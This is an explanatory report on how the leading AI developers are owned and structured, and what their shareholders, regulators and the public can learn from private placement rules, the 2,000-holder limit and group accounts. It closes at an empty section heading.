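# Private ownership, corporate structure and public accountability of AI developers

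## Who owns the leading AI developers, and what public accountability means

AI developers are companies that train their own large AI models. Until 2026, several of the most prominent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were private and did not publish regular audited financial reports. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic listed its shares in November, while OpenAI postponed its listing. Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had been reporting to stock market investors for years.

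All of these arrangements raise the same practical question of what outsiders can find out about an AI developer and what they can do with that information. Outsiders here are people who neither own nor work for the developer, such as customers, legislators or residents near a new data centre. Ownership affects both what people can find out and what they can do, because company law gives the right to information, and the right to act on it, mainly to owners.

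### Companies, parents and owners

A private company does not offer its shares to the general public and files no regular public reports with a securities regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies of any size can be private. Anthropic was still private on the eve of a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion five months earlier, in June, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange, and the company must publish regular accounts that an outside firm has audited. To go public in the United States, a company files a registration statement (Form S-1), which describes its business, finances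 and owners to prospective buyers.

Many AI developers belong to corporate groups. A holding company mainly owns other companies, and a subsidiary is a company that another company controls. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described XAI Holdings as the owner of both Elon Musk's AI start-up, xAI, and the social network X. The Nightly's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Elon Musk looks to unify ambitions* reported that xAI then became a wholly owned subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX under their merger agreement.

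Outsiders checking that deal in February had little evidence beyond Musk's own announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) cited Nevada public records that named SpaceX as xAI's "managing member". Such records identify who runs a company but not what it earns or owes. Audited figures came only with the stock market listing, when SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) recast the group's past accounts to include xAI and X.

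A share register can also fail to show the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the shares or the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one special Anthropic share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A limited liability company holds the share, and Anthropic's seven co-founders own that company. Anthropic disclosed this link in its registration statement, a document that private companies do not publish.

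That special share carries no right to profits, so a holder's share of the votes can differ greatly from their share of the business. SpaceX gets a similar result by giving one class of shares ten votes each and the class it sells to the public one. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of its registration statement, put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for buyers in seven European countries, put it at 83.6%, although both documents assumed the same price of $135 a share. Either percentage is enough for Musk to decide who sits on the board.

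### Ownership in December 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Parent | Who holds the votes | Are audited accounts public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it | The Foundation appoints the directors | No |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | None | Co-founders' company has 50.1% on most matters; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors | Yes |
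| xAI | Subsidiary of a Texas corporation listed since June 2026 | SpaceX | Elon Musk, with 82–84% of SpaceX's votes at the time of the offering | For SpaceX as a group, with some figures for its AI segment |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed group | Alphabet, through Google | Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority | For Alphabet as a group; a British subsidiary also files accounts |
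| Meta | Listed corporation | None | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority | Yes |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation | None | Dispersed shareholders, one vote per share | Yes |
| Mistral | Private French company | None | Founders and investors; full split not public | No regular reports to the market; French law requires an annual filing with the company register |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | None confirmed; close ties to the fund High-Flyer | Founder Liang Wenfeng | No |
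| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | None | Zhipu: one vote per share; MiniMax: extra votes for founder shares | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private US company | None known | Not public | No |
| Thinking Machines | Private US public benefit corporation | None known | Not public | No |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

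Chinese company records that journalists examined in 2025 placed control of DeepSeek with its founder, Liang, largely through partnerships. Press accounts often call High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund Liang also founded, DeepSeek's parent. The fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, but the records did not place control with it. Liang can give DeepSeek orders in either case, but whether the fund is the parent affects whose losses would endanger DeepSeek, and no public accounts settle that question.

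Outsiders learn about Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines mostly from funding announcements and news reports, which go out of date without warning. Even careful surveys soon become outdated. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation and OpenAI as a nonprofit with a profit-capped subsidiary. By February 2026 OpenAI had reorganised and xAI had a new owner. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, as are Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which also train large models and have traded there for years.

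### What counts as accountability

The table shows who can give a developer orders, but not who can demand an explanation from it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

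The definition includes a duty to give an account because an actor without one can choose what to reveal and when to stop. It includes questioning because otherwise the forum can only listen. Scholars have argued over the last part, the possibility of consequences, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens argues that this possibility separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can include a resignation, a veto or damaging publicity as well as legal penalties. They need not follow in every case, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes bad management, for example, usually has to leave the remedy to parliament.

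This narrow definition excludes several things that companies and governments call accountability. Transparency is a precondition for it, but a company can publish a document online without giving any particular reader a right to reply. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability means giving reasons for past conduct. Control is broader, since a majority shareholder can issue an instruction without hearing an explanation. An AI developer could therefore publish long safety reports, invite comments on its policies and obey its founder without being accountable to the public in Bovens's sense.

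Bovens had European institutions and officials in mind, and his idea of accountability fits companies imperfectly. In a parliamentary democracy, a public agency answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. A company ultimately answers to whoever holds the voting rights, so people outside it have to rely on some other forum to hold it to account.

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 illustrates the difference. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days he was back under a largely new board. The board was a forum that could judge Altman and impose consequences,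 and employees and investors could then do the same to the board. The public received a brief statement of reasons and had no standing to ask for more. Even that was unusual, because companies typically settle such matters out of public view, as Fan and Nguyen note.

### Five forums and what each one learns

Bovens observes that public institutions face a "problem of many eyes" because they answer to many forums, which want different information and judge by different standards. AI developers face the same problem, and what a company tells one forum may never reach the others.

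Shareholders come first in company law. Fan and Nguyen explain that in a typical start-up, venture capital firms take seats on the board and often hold most of the votes, which lets them influence budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers. These investors can get answers from managers because they can replace them, and they have no general duty to share what they learn. A stock market listing lets anyone read the company's reports without buying a share, but it may do little to spread power. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its registration statement that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Those buyers can still sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them.

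Regulators often see a document long before the public does. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and the public version appeared on 26 October. For almost five months, SEC staff could examine a text that customers, journalists and small investors could not. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that OpenAI also filed confidentially in June. Because no listing has followed, the public has not seen the draft OpenAI gave the SEC.

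Securities regulators also have a narrow role. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, approved SpaceX's European prospectus only as meeting "the standards of completeness, comprehensibility and consistency". According to the prospectus, this approval is not an endorsement of the company. The test does not cover the safety of SpaceX's AI models. Other regulators may examine safety, privacy or competition, each within the limits of its own statute.

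Tax authorities can demand a company's records, reassess its tax bill and impose penalties, but they keep what they learn confidential. In the United States, federal law generally bars the Internal Revenue Service from releasing a company's tax return. A listed company publishes a tax figure in its audited accounts, but outsiders may have no figure for a private company.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents and can make executives testify under oath. Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards set before the dispute. But a court can act only when someone with the legal right to sue brings a case, and it decides only the claim in that case. Judges can seal trade secrets, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out in open court. Lawsuits can reveal a lot to the public, but what they reveal depends on who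 sues and over what.

The public is the weakest of the five forums. Bovens uses the term "social accountability" for relations with interest groups, customers and citizens, but doubts that many of these fully qualify as accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing. Users can cancel a subscription and journalists can ask questions, though the company can decline to answer. To do more, outsiders usually have to get another forum to act, by complaining to a regulator or persuading a legislature. They need information to do that, so a report that goes only to the board or the tax office doesn't help them.

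Corporate groups can also make it hard for a forum to establish who did what, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". When Bloomberg reported on the SpaceX merger, xAI was under growing regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. Anyone with a complaint about such images first has to work out whether the AI subsidiary, the social network or the parent company should answer it.

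### Scrutiny and market pressure

People who worry about powerful AI developers disagree about whether private ownership makes matters worse. It lets a company that affects millions of people choose who sees its accounts and who may question its managers. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's own registration statement warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a company that describes its product in those terms has a weak case for avoiding public scrutiny. But private ownership may also protect costly safety decisions from shareholders who want quick growth. Altman argued along these lines in September 2026, when he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. Anthropic's trust is also a response to concern about impatient investors. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a way to let the board put long-term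 safety ahead of short-term commercial pressure. The trust now faces a harder test. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

The argument from market pressure has some force, but private companies also face pressure from investors. Venture capital firms want returns, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its investors and staff overturned the board's decision in 2023. Listing a company also doesn't always give impatient shareholders power, as the voting arrangements at SpaceX and Anthropic show. The case against private ownership is also limited, because audited accounts are mostly about money and may contain little on how a developer tests a dangerous model. The two sides are partly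 arguing about different things, since critics of private ownership want information to reach outsiders, while its defenders want to keep investors from steering safety decisions. A law could require a private company to publish audited accounts without requiring it to list its shares.

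## How AI companies raise billions without reporting to the public

US law requires some unlisted companies to publish audited accounts, but an AI developer can raise tens of billions of dollars without having to do so. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of shares and other securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs what a company must keep publishing afterwards. To stay private, a developer needs an exemption from the 1933 Act and has to stay below a size limit in the 1934 Act.

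### Selling shares privately

FINRA's *Private Placements*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that a company must register any offer of securities with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers sales that involve no public offering. According to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), buyers must understand finance or be able to bear the risk, and must have access to the kind of information a prospectus contains. No rule sets the exemption's exact limits. If a company offers securities to even one person who does not meet the conditions for buyers, the whole sale may break the law.

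Regulation D, a set of SEC rules, offers a safer route. Its Rule 506(b) lets a company raise unlimited sums from any number of accredited investors, as long as it does not advertise the sale. Accredited investors are mainly institutions and wealthy people, including anyone who earns over $200,000 a year or has a net worth above $1 million. The company can also sell to as many as 35 other people who know enough to judge the investment, but it must then give them financial statements. It does not have to give accredited investors any particular document, so selling only to them is simplest. Rule 506(c) allows advertising if every buyer is accredited.

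Within 15 days of the first sale, the company must file a notice called Form D with the SEC. Securities Lawyer 101, a legal information site, describes it as a brief filing that names the company's owners and promoters but contains little other information. The form discloses that a sale took place, but not the company's profits or debts.

These rules don't limit how much a company can raise in a private sale, and OpenAI's private sales have grown quickly. The company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). On 31 March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion. The round was one and a half times the size of Anthropic's record listing. Some of the money may never arrive, because $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI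 going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported. Even without that $35 billion, the round is larger than Anthropic's listing. Anthropic also raised money from private investors before it listed. In May 2026 Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* reported that it had held talks to raise tens of billions of dollars, probably at a record valuation.

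A 1996 change in the law helped create investors who can invest such large sums. Until then, a private investment fund could have at most 100 investors. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act lifted that cap for funds that admit only "qualified purchasers", who must be considerably richer than accredited investors. Renée Jones, a Boston College law professor who ran the SEC's corporation finance division from 2021 to 2023, considers it one of the two laws that did most to let companies stay private. She said in Legal Talk Network's *We need to rein in Silicon Valley unicorns, says law prof* (2026) that private funds grew from about $200 billion in 1996 to more than $9 trillion at the end of 2024. BC Law Magazine's *Taking on 'Untamed Unicorns'* (2026), an article about her book, puts the later figure at over $15 trillion. Jones also credits economic and cultural changes for the growth.

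### The 2,000-holder limit

The other law Jones singles out is the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of 2012, or JOBS Act, which raised the size limit in section 12(g) of the 1934 Act. Jones (2019) told Congress that a company comes under the duty to report if it registers an offering, lists on an exchange, or reaches that limit. Congress added section 12(g) in 1964, partly because ordinary investors were buying shares that traded outside the exchanges, in companies that had no duty to report.

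The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* sets out the current test for registration. A company must register a class of shares if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in assets and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. It has 120 days to register and must then file annual and quarterly reports.

Any large AI developer has far more than $10 million in assets, so whether it must report publicly depends on how many holders its shares have. Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders, accredited or not. The JOBS Act raised it and also let companies leave out employees who received their shares as pay, a large group at many technology start-ups. Alon-Beck and Livingstone (2023) point out in *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* that the limit applies to each class of shares separately, so a company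 with several classes can have more than 2,000 holders in all.

The old limit's effect on companies is less clear. Jones cites Facebook, which she says decided to list because it had to become a reporting company when it reached 500 holders. SEC staff estimated in 2012 that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of section 12(g) would not have had to under the new limit, according to a summary by Widener Law. But Alon-Beck and Livingstone note that fewer than 3% of companies that went public between 2000 and 2012 had more than 400 holders. This suggests that the limit did not force most of them to list, although some may have kept their number of holders low to avoid it.

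Alon-Beck and Livingstone collected the filings of unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, that went public in the ten years after 2012. They found that the average number of holders of record had doubled and would have exceeded the old limit. A growing number of companies had exceeded even the new limit before listing.

### How 3,600 investors can count as 40

A holder of record is whoever the company's share register lists as the owner. Under eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, the official rule on counting holders, a corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation normally counts as one person. That includes a special-purpose vehicle, in this case a separate legal entity set up solely to pool investors' money and buy shares in one company.

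Suppose a private AI developer sells shares to 40 investment vehicles, each with 90 investors. If those 3,600 people bought shares directly, the developer would pass the 2,000-holder limit and have to publish reports. Because its register lists only the vehicles, it normally counts 40 holders. It is also far below the limit of 500 non-accredited holders, even if none of the vehicles is accredited.

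Ninety is a realistic number because the cap of 100 investors still generally applies to vehicles that admit people who are not qualified purchasers. Each vehicle also sells securities to its investors, so it needs its own exemption from registration.

An exception to the rule on counting holders requires a company to count the beneficial owners if it knows, or has reason to know, that a form of ownership is "used primarily to circumvent" section 12(g). The developer in the example would then have 3,600 holders and have to report. The test is hard to meet, however, because someone has to show both what the company knew and what the arrangement was mainly for. A vehicle can have other purposes, such as saving the company from dealing with hundreds of small shareholders.

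Facebook came close to testing the safeguard. In late 2010, when the company was nearing 500 holders, reports emerged that Goldman Sachs planned to pool many wealthy clients' money in one vehicle that would invest in Facebook. Langevoort and Thompson (2013), in *“Publicness” in Contemporary Securities Regulation After the JOBS Act*, think the safeguard probably should have covered such a vehicle if its shares were to trade widely. The question remained unsettled because press coverage put the deal's private-sale exemption in the United States at risk, and Goldman reportedly offered the investment only abroad.

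Courts have given little guidance since. Langevoort and Thompson found only one clear ruling in almost fifty years, and it concerned a family business. The JOBS Act required the SEC to examine whether it needed new powers to enforce the safeguard. SEC staff concluded that the existing powers were adequate, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report* (2012), but that finding does not show how often the SEC would use them. The staff also said it was too early to judge how the higher limit would affect evasion. Jones says the SEC examined the growth of private markets again while she worked there but issued no rules to address it.

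### What investors learn in private

Large private investors do not have to rely on Form D, because they can bargain for information when they buy shares directly from a company. In a typical venture capital investment, a contract entitles the bigger shareholders to annual and quarterly accounts and often to the company's budget. The company also vouches for certain facts about its business in the sale contract. Langevoort and Thompson note that some private companies promise their investors the same reports that the SEC requires of listed companies.

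These contracts usually require the investor to keep the information confidential and to use it only to monitor the investment. The company has reason to insist on this, since its accounts could help a rival set prices or a supplier bargain harder. The investor has little reason to object, because it gains an advantage by knowing more than other buyers. Customers and nearby residents who might want the same accounts have no part in the negotiation.

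The contract also leaves out many people with money in the company. Someone who buys shares from an earlier investor has no direct agreement with the company, and someone who buys into an investment vehicle may receive only the information its manager passes on. Company law gives shareholders a separate but limited right to inspect records. Alon-Beck and Livingstone describe employees as the largest group of minority shareholders and argue that they lack the information to judge what their shares are worth or whether to stay in the job. Published accounts could therefore help employees as well as outsiders.

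### Employee share sales and unauthorised vehicles

Employees of a private company who want to sell their shares have to find a private buyer, and according to Axios most start-ups require the board to approve the sale. Many also have a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its existing investors buy the shares before an outsider can.

Section 12(g) gives companies another reason to control these sales. Its count of holders excludes people who received their shares under an employee pay plan, but an outsider who buys shares from an employee can add to the count. If 300 employees sell to 300 outsiders, the company may gain 300 holders of record, but it gains only one if they all sell to the same vehicle.

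In a notice first published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its shares without board approval was void and that it did not permit special-purpose vehicles to acquire them. It told people to assume that even indirect offers were invalid. By May, the notice listed eight firms, including the well-known trading platforms Forge and Hiive. Both told Axios that they handle only transfers the issuer has approved, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. Quartz (2026) reported that another listed firm, Unicorns Exchange, described itself as a matchmaking service whose users must evaluate deals themselves. A later version of the notice names only Unicorns Exchange, though Anthropic adds that removing a firm does not mean it approves of that firm's investments.

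The ban was probably difficult to enforce. Axios found that many vehicles claimed to hold Anthropic shares and that some had filed notices with the SEC. Other vehicles sign a contract with an approved shareholder, who stays on the register and promises to pass on the gains, so the company may never learn of the arrangement. Delaware law also limits a company's ability to restrict shares that people already own. Axios expected Anthropic to avoid a legal fight that could delay its listing. It reported that SpaceX, by contrast, seemed not to mind the many vehicles among its shareholders.

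Anthropic's policy may have protected people from fraud and kept its share register short, but it did nothing to inform those who had already invested. A buyer whose transfer the company treats as void has no shareholder rights, including the right to see its accounts. The warning also shows that a share register can be a poor measure of how many people have money at stake in an AI developer.

### Savers who own shares through funds

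Many people own small stakes in private companies without having chosen to. Mutual funds, which pool ordinary savers' money, began buying shares in large start-ups as these stayed private for longer. Jones gives the example of the fund manager Fidelity, which invested in Uber and the office-sharing company WeWork and lost much of its investment when WeWork failed. Savers may hold such funds through a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account. A fund counts as one holder of record however many people have invested in it.

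OpenAI's 2026 round reached individuals more directly. It raised more than $3 billion from individual investors through banks, according to Chowdhry in *OpenAI*. investingLive's *OpenAI lands record $122 billion raise ahead of expected blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported plans to include OpenAI in exchange-traded funds run by the investment firm ARK. Anyone can buy shares in an exchange-traded fund, accredited or not. Such funds publish their holdings and the estimated values of those holdings, but they do not give investors OpenAI's accounts.

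Jones fears this will go further. She objects to US Department of Labor proposals that would make it easier to put private investments into 401(k) plans, because professional investors could use the plans to sell overvalued shares to people who know less. The risk to a saver depends on how much of their fund is in private companies, since a diversified fund can absorb the loss of a small holding. A saver with 1% of their pension in OpenAI faces less risk than an employee with most of their wealth in its shares.

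### Should large private companies have to report?

Elisabeth de Fontenay, a law professor at Duke University, describes the older system as a bargain in which companies accepted the burden of disclosure in return for the exclusive right to raise money from the general public. In *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017), she argues that this bargain has broken down because private companies can now raise large sums without disclosing. They also benefit from what listed companies publish, since investors use those accounts and share prices to value private businesses. For example, since Anthropic published its registration statement in October 2026, OpenAI and its investors have been able to study a close rival's finances, while Anthropic's shareholders cannot study OpenAI's.

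Langevoort and Thompson look beyond the interests of investors and argue that society expects large, powerful institutions to be open, and that this expectation has shaped securities law more than lawyers usually admit. They would reserve the full set of duties for companies with a large effect on society and ask less of smaller ones. In their view, the JOBS Act amounted to a "de facto repeal" of section 12(g) because it raised the limit on the number of owners but kept an outdated way to count them. They suggest that how heavily investors trade a company's shares would be a better measure.

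Jones is more concerned with misconduct. She argues that secrecy lets a start-up grow powerful before rivals, employees or regulators can see what it is doing. Her main example is Theranos, which raised large sums for a blood test that did not work. She thinks its directors would probably have demanded more proof if they had expected to take the company public. That is plausible, but listed companies also commit fraud. Enron and WorldCom both filed regular reports before their frauds came to light in 2001 and 2002. Reporting gives outsiders more chances to detect fraud, but they can still miss it.

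Defenders of the present system reply that compulsory reporting costs too much for what it achieves. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Securities Regulation* calls on Congress to repeal all mandatory disclosure and replace it, if at all, only with rules shown to work without undue cost. The expense is a serious matter for a small company, but a weak objection for a developer that can raise $122 billion and whose largest investors can insist on proper accounts anyway. De Fontenay also doubts that cost explains why fewer companies go public. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2017), she points out that the decline began well before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for listed companies.

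The more serious worry is that detailed accounts could show rivals how much a developer spends on computing or how far it depends on a few customers. But listed developers already accept that risk, and a rule that covered every large developer would expose them all to it.

Defenders can also point out that investors in private sales can often look after themselves. Langevoort and Thompson partly agree. Large investors can negotiate for information, sue over false statements and spread their losses, so regulators with few staff may reasonably protect other people first. Compulsory disclosure may add little for a few strong shareholders who already supervise managers closely. The argument weakens as the number of owners grows, because each must then pay for the same research or go without it. Large institutions also judged risk badly before the 2008 financial crisis.

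None of this helps people who depend on a developer without investing in it. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini accepts that most private companies, however large, should be free to keep their finances private. She makes an exception for the leading AI developers because so many businesses now rely on their models. She notes that a developer could have 200 institutional shareholders and a value of $500 billion and still fall below the limit in section 12(g).

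Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's fundraising, or about 90%. Three shareholders are far below even the old limit of 500, so counting the people behind each investment vehicle would do little to bring this kind of fundraising under the reporting rules. Some proposals would therefore tie the duty to report to a company's value or revenue.

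## What group accounts and separate financing companies leave out

Even a company that must publish accounts usually publishes them for its whole group, so the figures for an AI developer inside a larger business can be hard to separate from the rest. How much outsiders can see depends partly on accounting rules and partly on how the parent organises its business.

### Consolidation and segments

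Under consolidation, a parent company adds its subsidiaries' revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own and reports them as if the group were one company. This spares investors from adding up hundreds of separate accounts. The parent also removes sales within the group, which stops the group from inflating its revenue by trading with itself. If one subsidiary charges another $2 billion for research, that sum does not count as group revenue because no money has come in from outside.

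Segment reporting restores some of the detail that group accounts leave out. US accounting rules require a listed company to report separate results for the parts of its business that top management reviews separately, generally once a part reaches 10% of the group's revenue, profit or assets. The published breakdown therefore follows the company's internal organisation. A group may have to show what its AI research earns or loses if it runs that research as a separate business, but may not have to if it treats the research as a shared service.

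SpaceX's group total for 2025 does not show the much larger loss in its AI business. The group had an operating loss of $2.6 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Tunguz, a venture capitalist, breaks down the results using the same filing. The AI business lost nearly twice its revenue of $3.2 billion, or about $6.4 billion. The satellite internet business, Starlink, made $4.4 billion, and the space business lost about $0.7 billion.

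### Google DeepMind in two sets of accounts

Alphabet reports Google as two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud, and groups its other businesses as Other Bets. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is in none of these three segments. According to *Item 1. Business* in Alphabet's annual report, the group has centralised its work on frontier models and reports it under "Alphabet-level activities".

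Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that that line also covers philanthropy, redundancy payments, some legal and personnel costs, and certain fines. It can therefore change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet took a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines in the third quarter of 2026. If Alphabet put that charge under Alphabet-level activities, the line grew by $1 billion without any extra spending on models.

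Alphabet counts business customers' payments for Gemini Enterprise as Cloud revenue and consumers' AI subscriptions as Services revenue. If Gemini improves Google's search engine, any benefit goes into advertising revenue, so an outsider can't compare what Gemini costs with what it earns.

British law requires DeepMind Technologies Limited, a London company, to file its own accounts at Companies House, the UK company register. The table compares DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 with Alphabet's reporting. Group revenue is from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

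| | Alphabet's group reports | DeepMind Technologies' UK accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with no figure for DeepMind | £1,325 million in 2024, all from other Alphabet companies |
| Profit | No figure for DeepMind | £174 million in 2024 |
| Staff | Group totals | No employees of its own; £1,012 million of staff and related costs charged by other Alphabet companies |
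| Equipment | Group totals | £176,000 of furniture and fittings |
| Delay | About four weeks after the quarter ends | About nine months after the year ends |

The British figures cover a legal entity, not the research organisation known as Google DeepMind. Alphabet formed that organisation in 2023 by combining DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, an AI research group within Google. DeepMind's directors report that the change did not affect the British company's operations.

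DeepMind's profit also doesn't show whether its research pays for itself. Other Alphabet companies buy the research at a price that includes a margin, so the profit depends on terms set inside the group. In 2024 turnover fell by 13% while profit rose by 54%, and the accounts contain no explanation for the wider margin. Alphabet's consolidated accounts exclude all of this turnover.

The largest omission is probably computing. Apart from staff and related costs, the company's administration expenses were only about £102 million, which would not cover much training of large models. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of less than one megawatt, whereas a large AI data centre can use hundreds of megawatts. Most of the computers and the power they use must therefore be in other Alphabet companies' accounts.

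British rules also let DeepMind leave out a cash flow statement, its dealings with other wholly owned Alphabet companies and the pay of its senior managers. Part of the justification is that its parent publishes group accounts, but those do not show DeepMind separately. DeepMind's auditor, Ernst & Young, addresses its report only to the company's shareholders, and the sole shareholder is another Alphabet company.

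Filing is also slow. *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a page on the company-data site CompTrack, lists 2 October 2025 as the filing date for DeepMind's 2024 accounts and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the next set. Someone checking in the summer of 2026 could therefore still have been relying on 2024 figures.

OpenAI's British subsidiary reveals more about staff pay than DeepMind does, even though its parent is private. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and staff costs of £258 million. Because the subsidiary employs its own people, outsiders can calculate an average cost of about £2.3 million each. They can't do the same for DeepMind, because its accounts give a total staff cost but no number of staff.

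### xAI before and after its mergers

xAI began in 2023 as a private company, and outsiders had little official financial information beyond the brief Form D notices of its share sales. In March 2025 Musk announced that it had bought X, the former Twitter, in exchange for shares. By Musk's account, the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk controlled both companies, so those values did not come from a negotiation between independent owners. Twitter had published quarterly accounts until Musk took it private in 2022, but the new parent, X.AI Holdings, published none.

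Outsiders first saw audited figures in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) on 20 May 2026, months after SpaceX had bought xAI. The AI segment lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The segment also accounted for $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion SpaceX invested in equipment and other long-lived assets that quarter.

Even so, the segment is wider than xAI. Tunguz notes that it combines X's advertising, subscriptions and xAI's computing infrastructure. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue had reached $7.6 billion and overtaken Starlink's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That figure included income from xAI's chatbot, Grok, from leasing out computers, and from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had acquired.

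Much of this money may come from a competitor. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of company filings, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. That would be $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the AI segment's revenue, so the segment's growth could be a poor measure of demand for Grok.

### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

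A private developer's results can also appear in the accounts of a listed shareholder. A company with significant influence over another business, but not control, usually applies the equity method, recording its share of that business's profit or loss. Microsoft used this method for its stake in OpenAI, and reported that the investment reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025. In October, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Dividing $3.1 billion by 0.27 suggests that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter.

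Both numbers in this calculation are open to question. The $3.1 billion is the charge after the loss had lowered Microsoft's own tax bill. The charge before tax was $4.1 billion, which is closer to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss and raises the estimate to $15.2 billion.

The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's reorganisation on 28 October, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft put its earlier stake at 32.5%, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds, which implies that OpenAI lost $12.6 billion. Both loss estimates may be wrong, because Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI may not have divided losses in proportion to ownership. In the next quarter Microsoft recorded a net gain of $7.6 billion on OpenAI, largely because of the reorganisation, and dividing that gain by Microsoft's stake would have made OpenAI look very profitable.

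It is also unclear what kind of loss the estimate measures. Cape Fear Advisors cites OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Cape Fear attributes the gap mainly to changes in the value of securities that OpenAI had issued to investors, which add to the net loss without using cash. The Microsoft calculation can show that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter, but not how quickly it was using up cash.

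### Anthropic in other companies' filings

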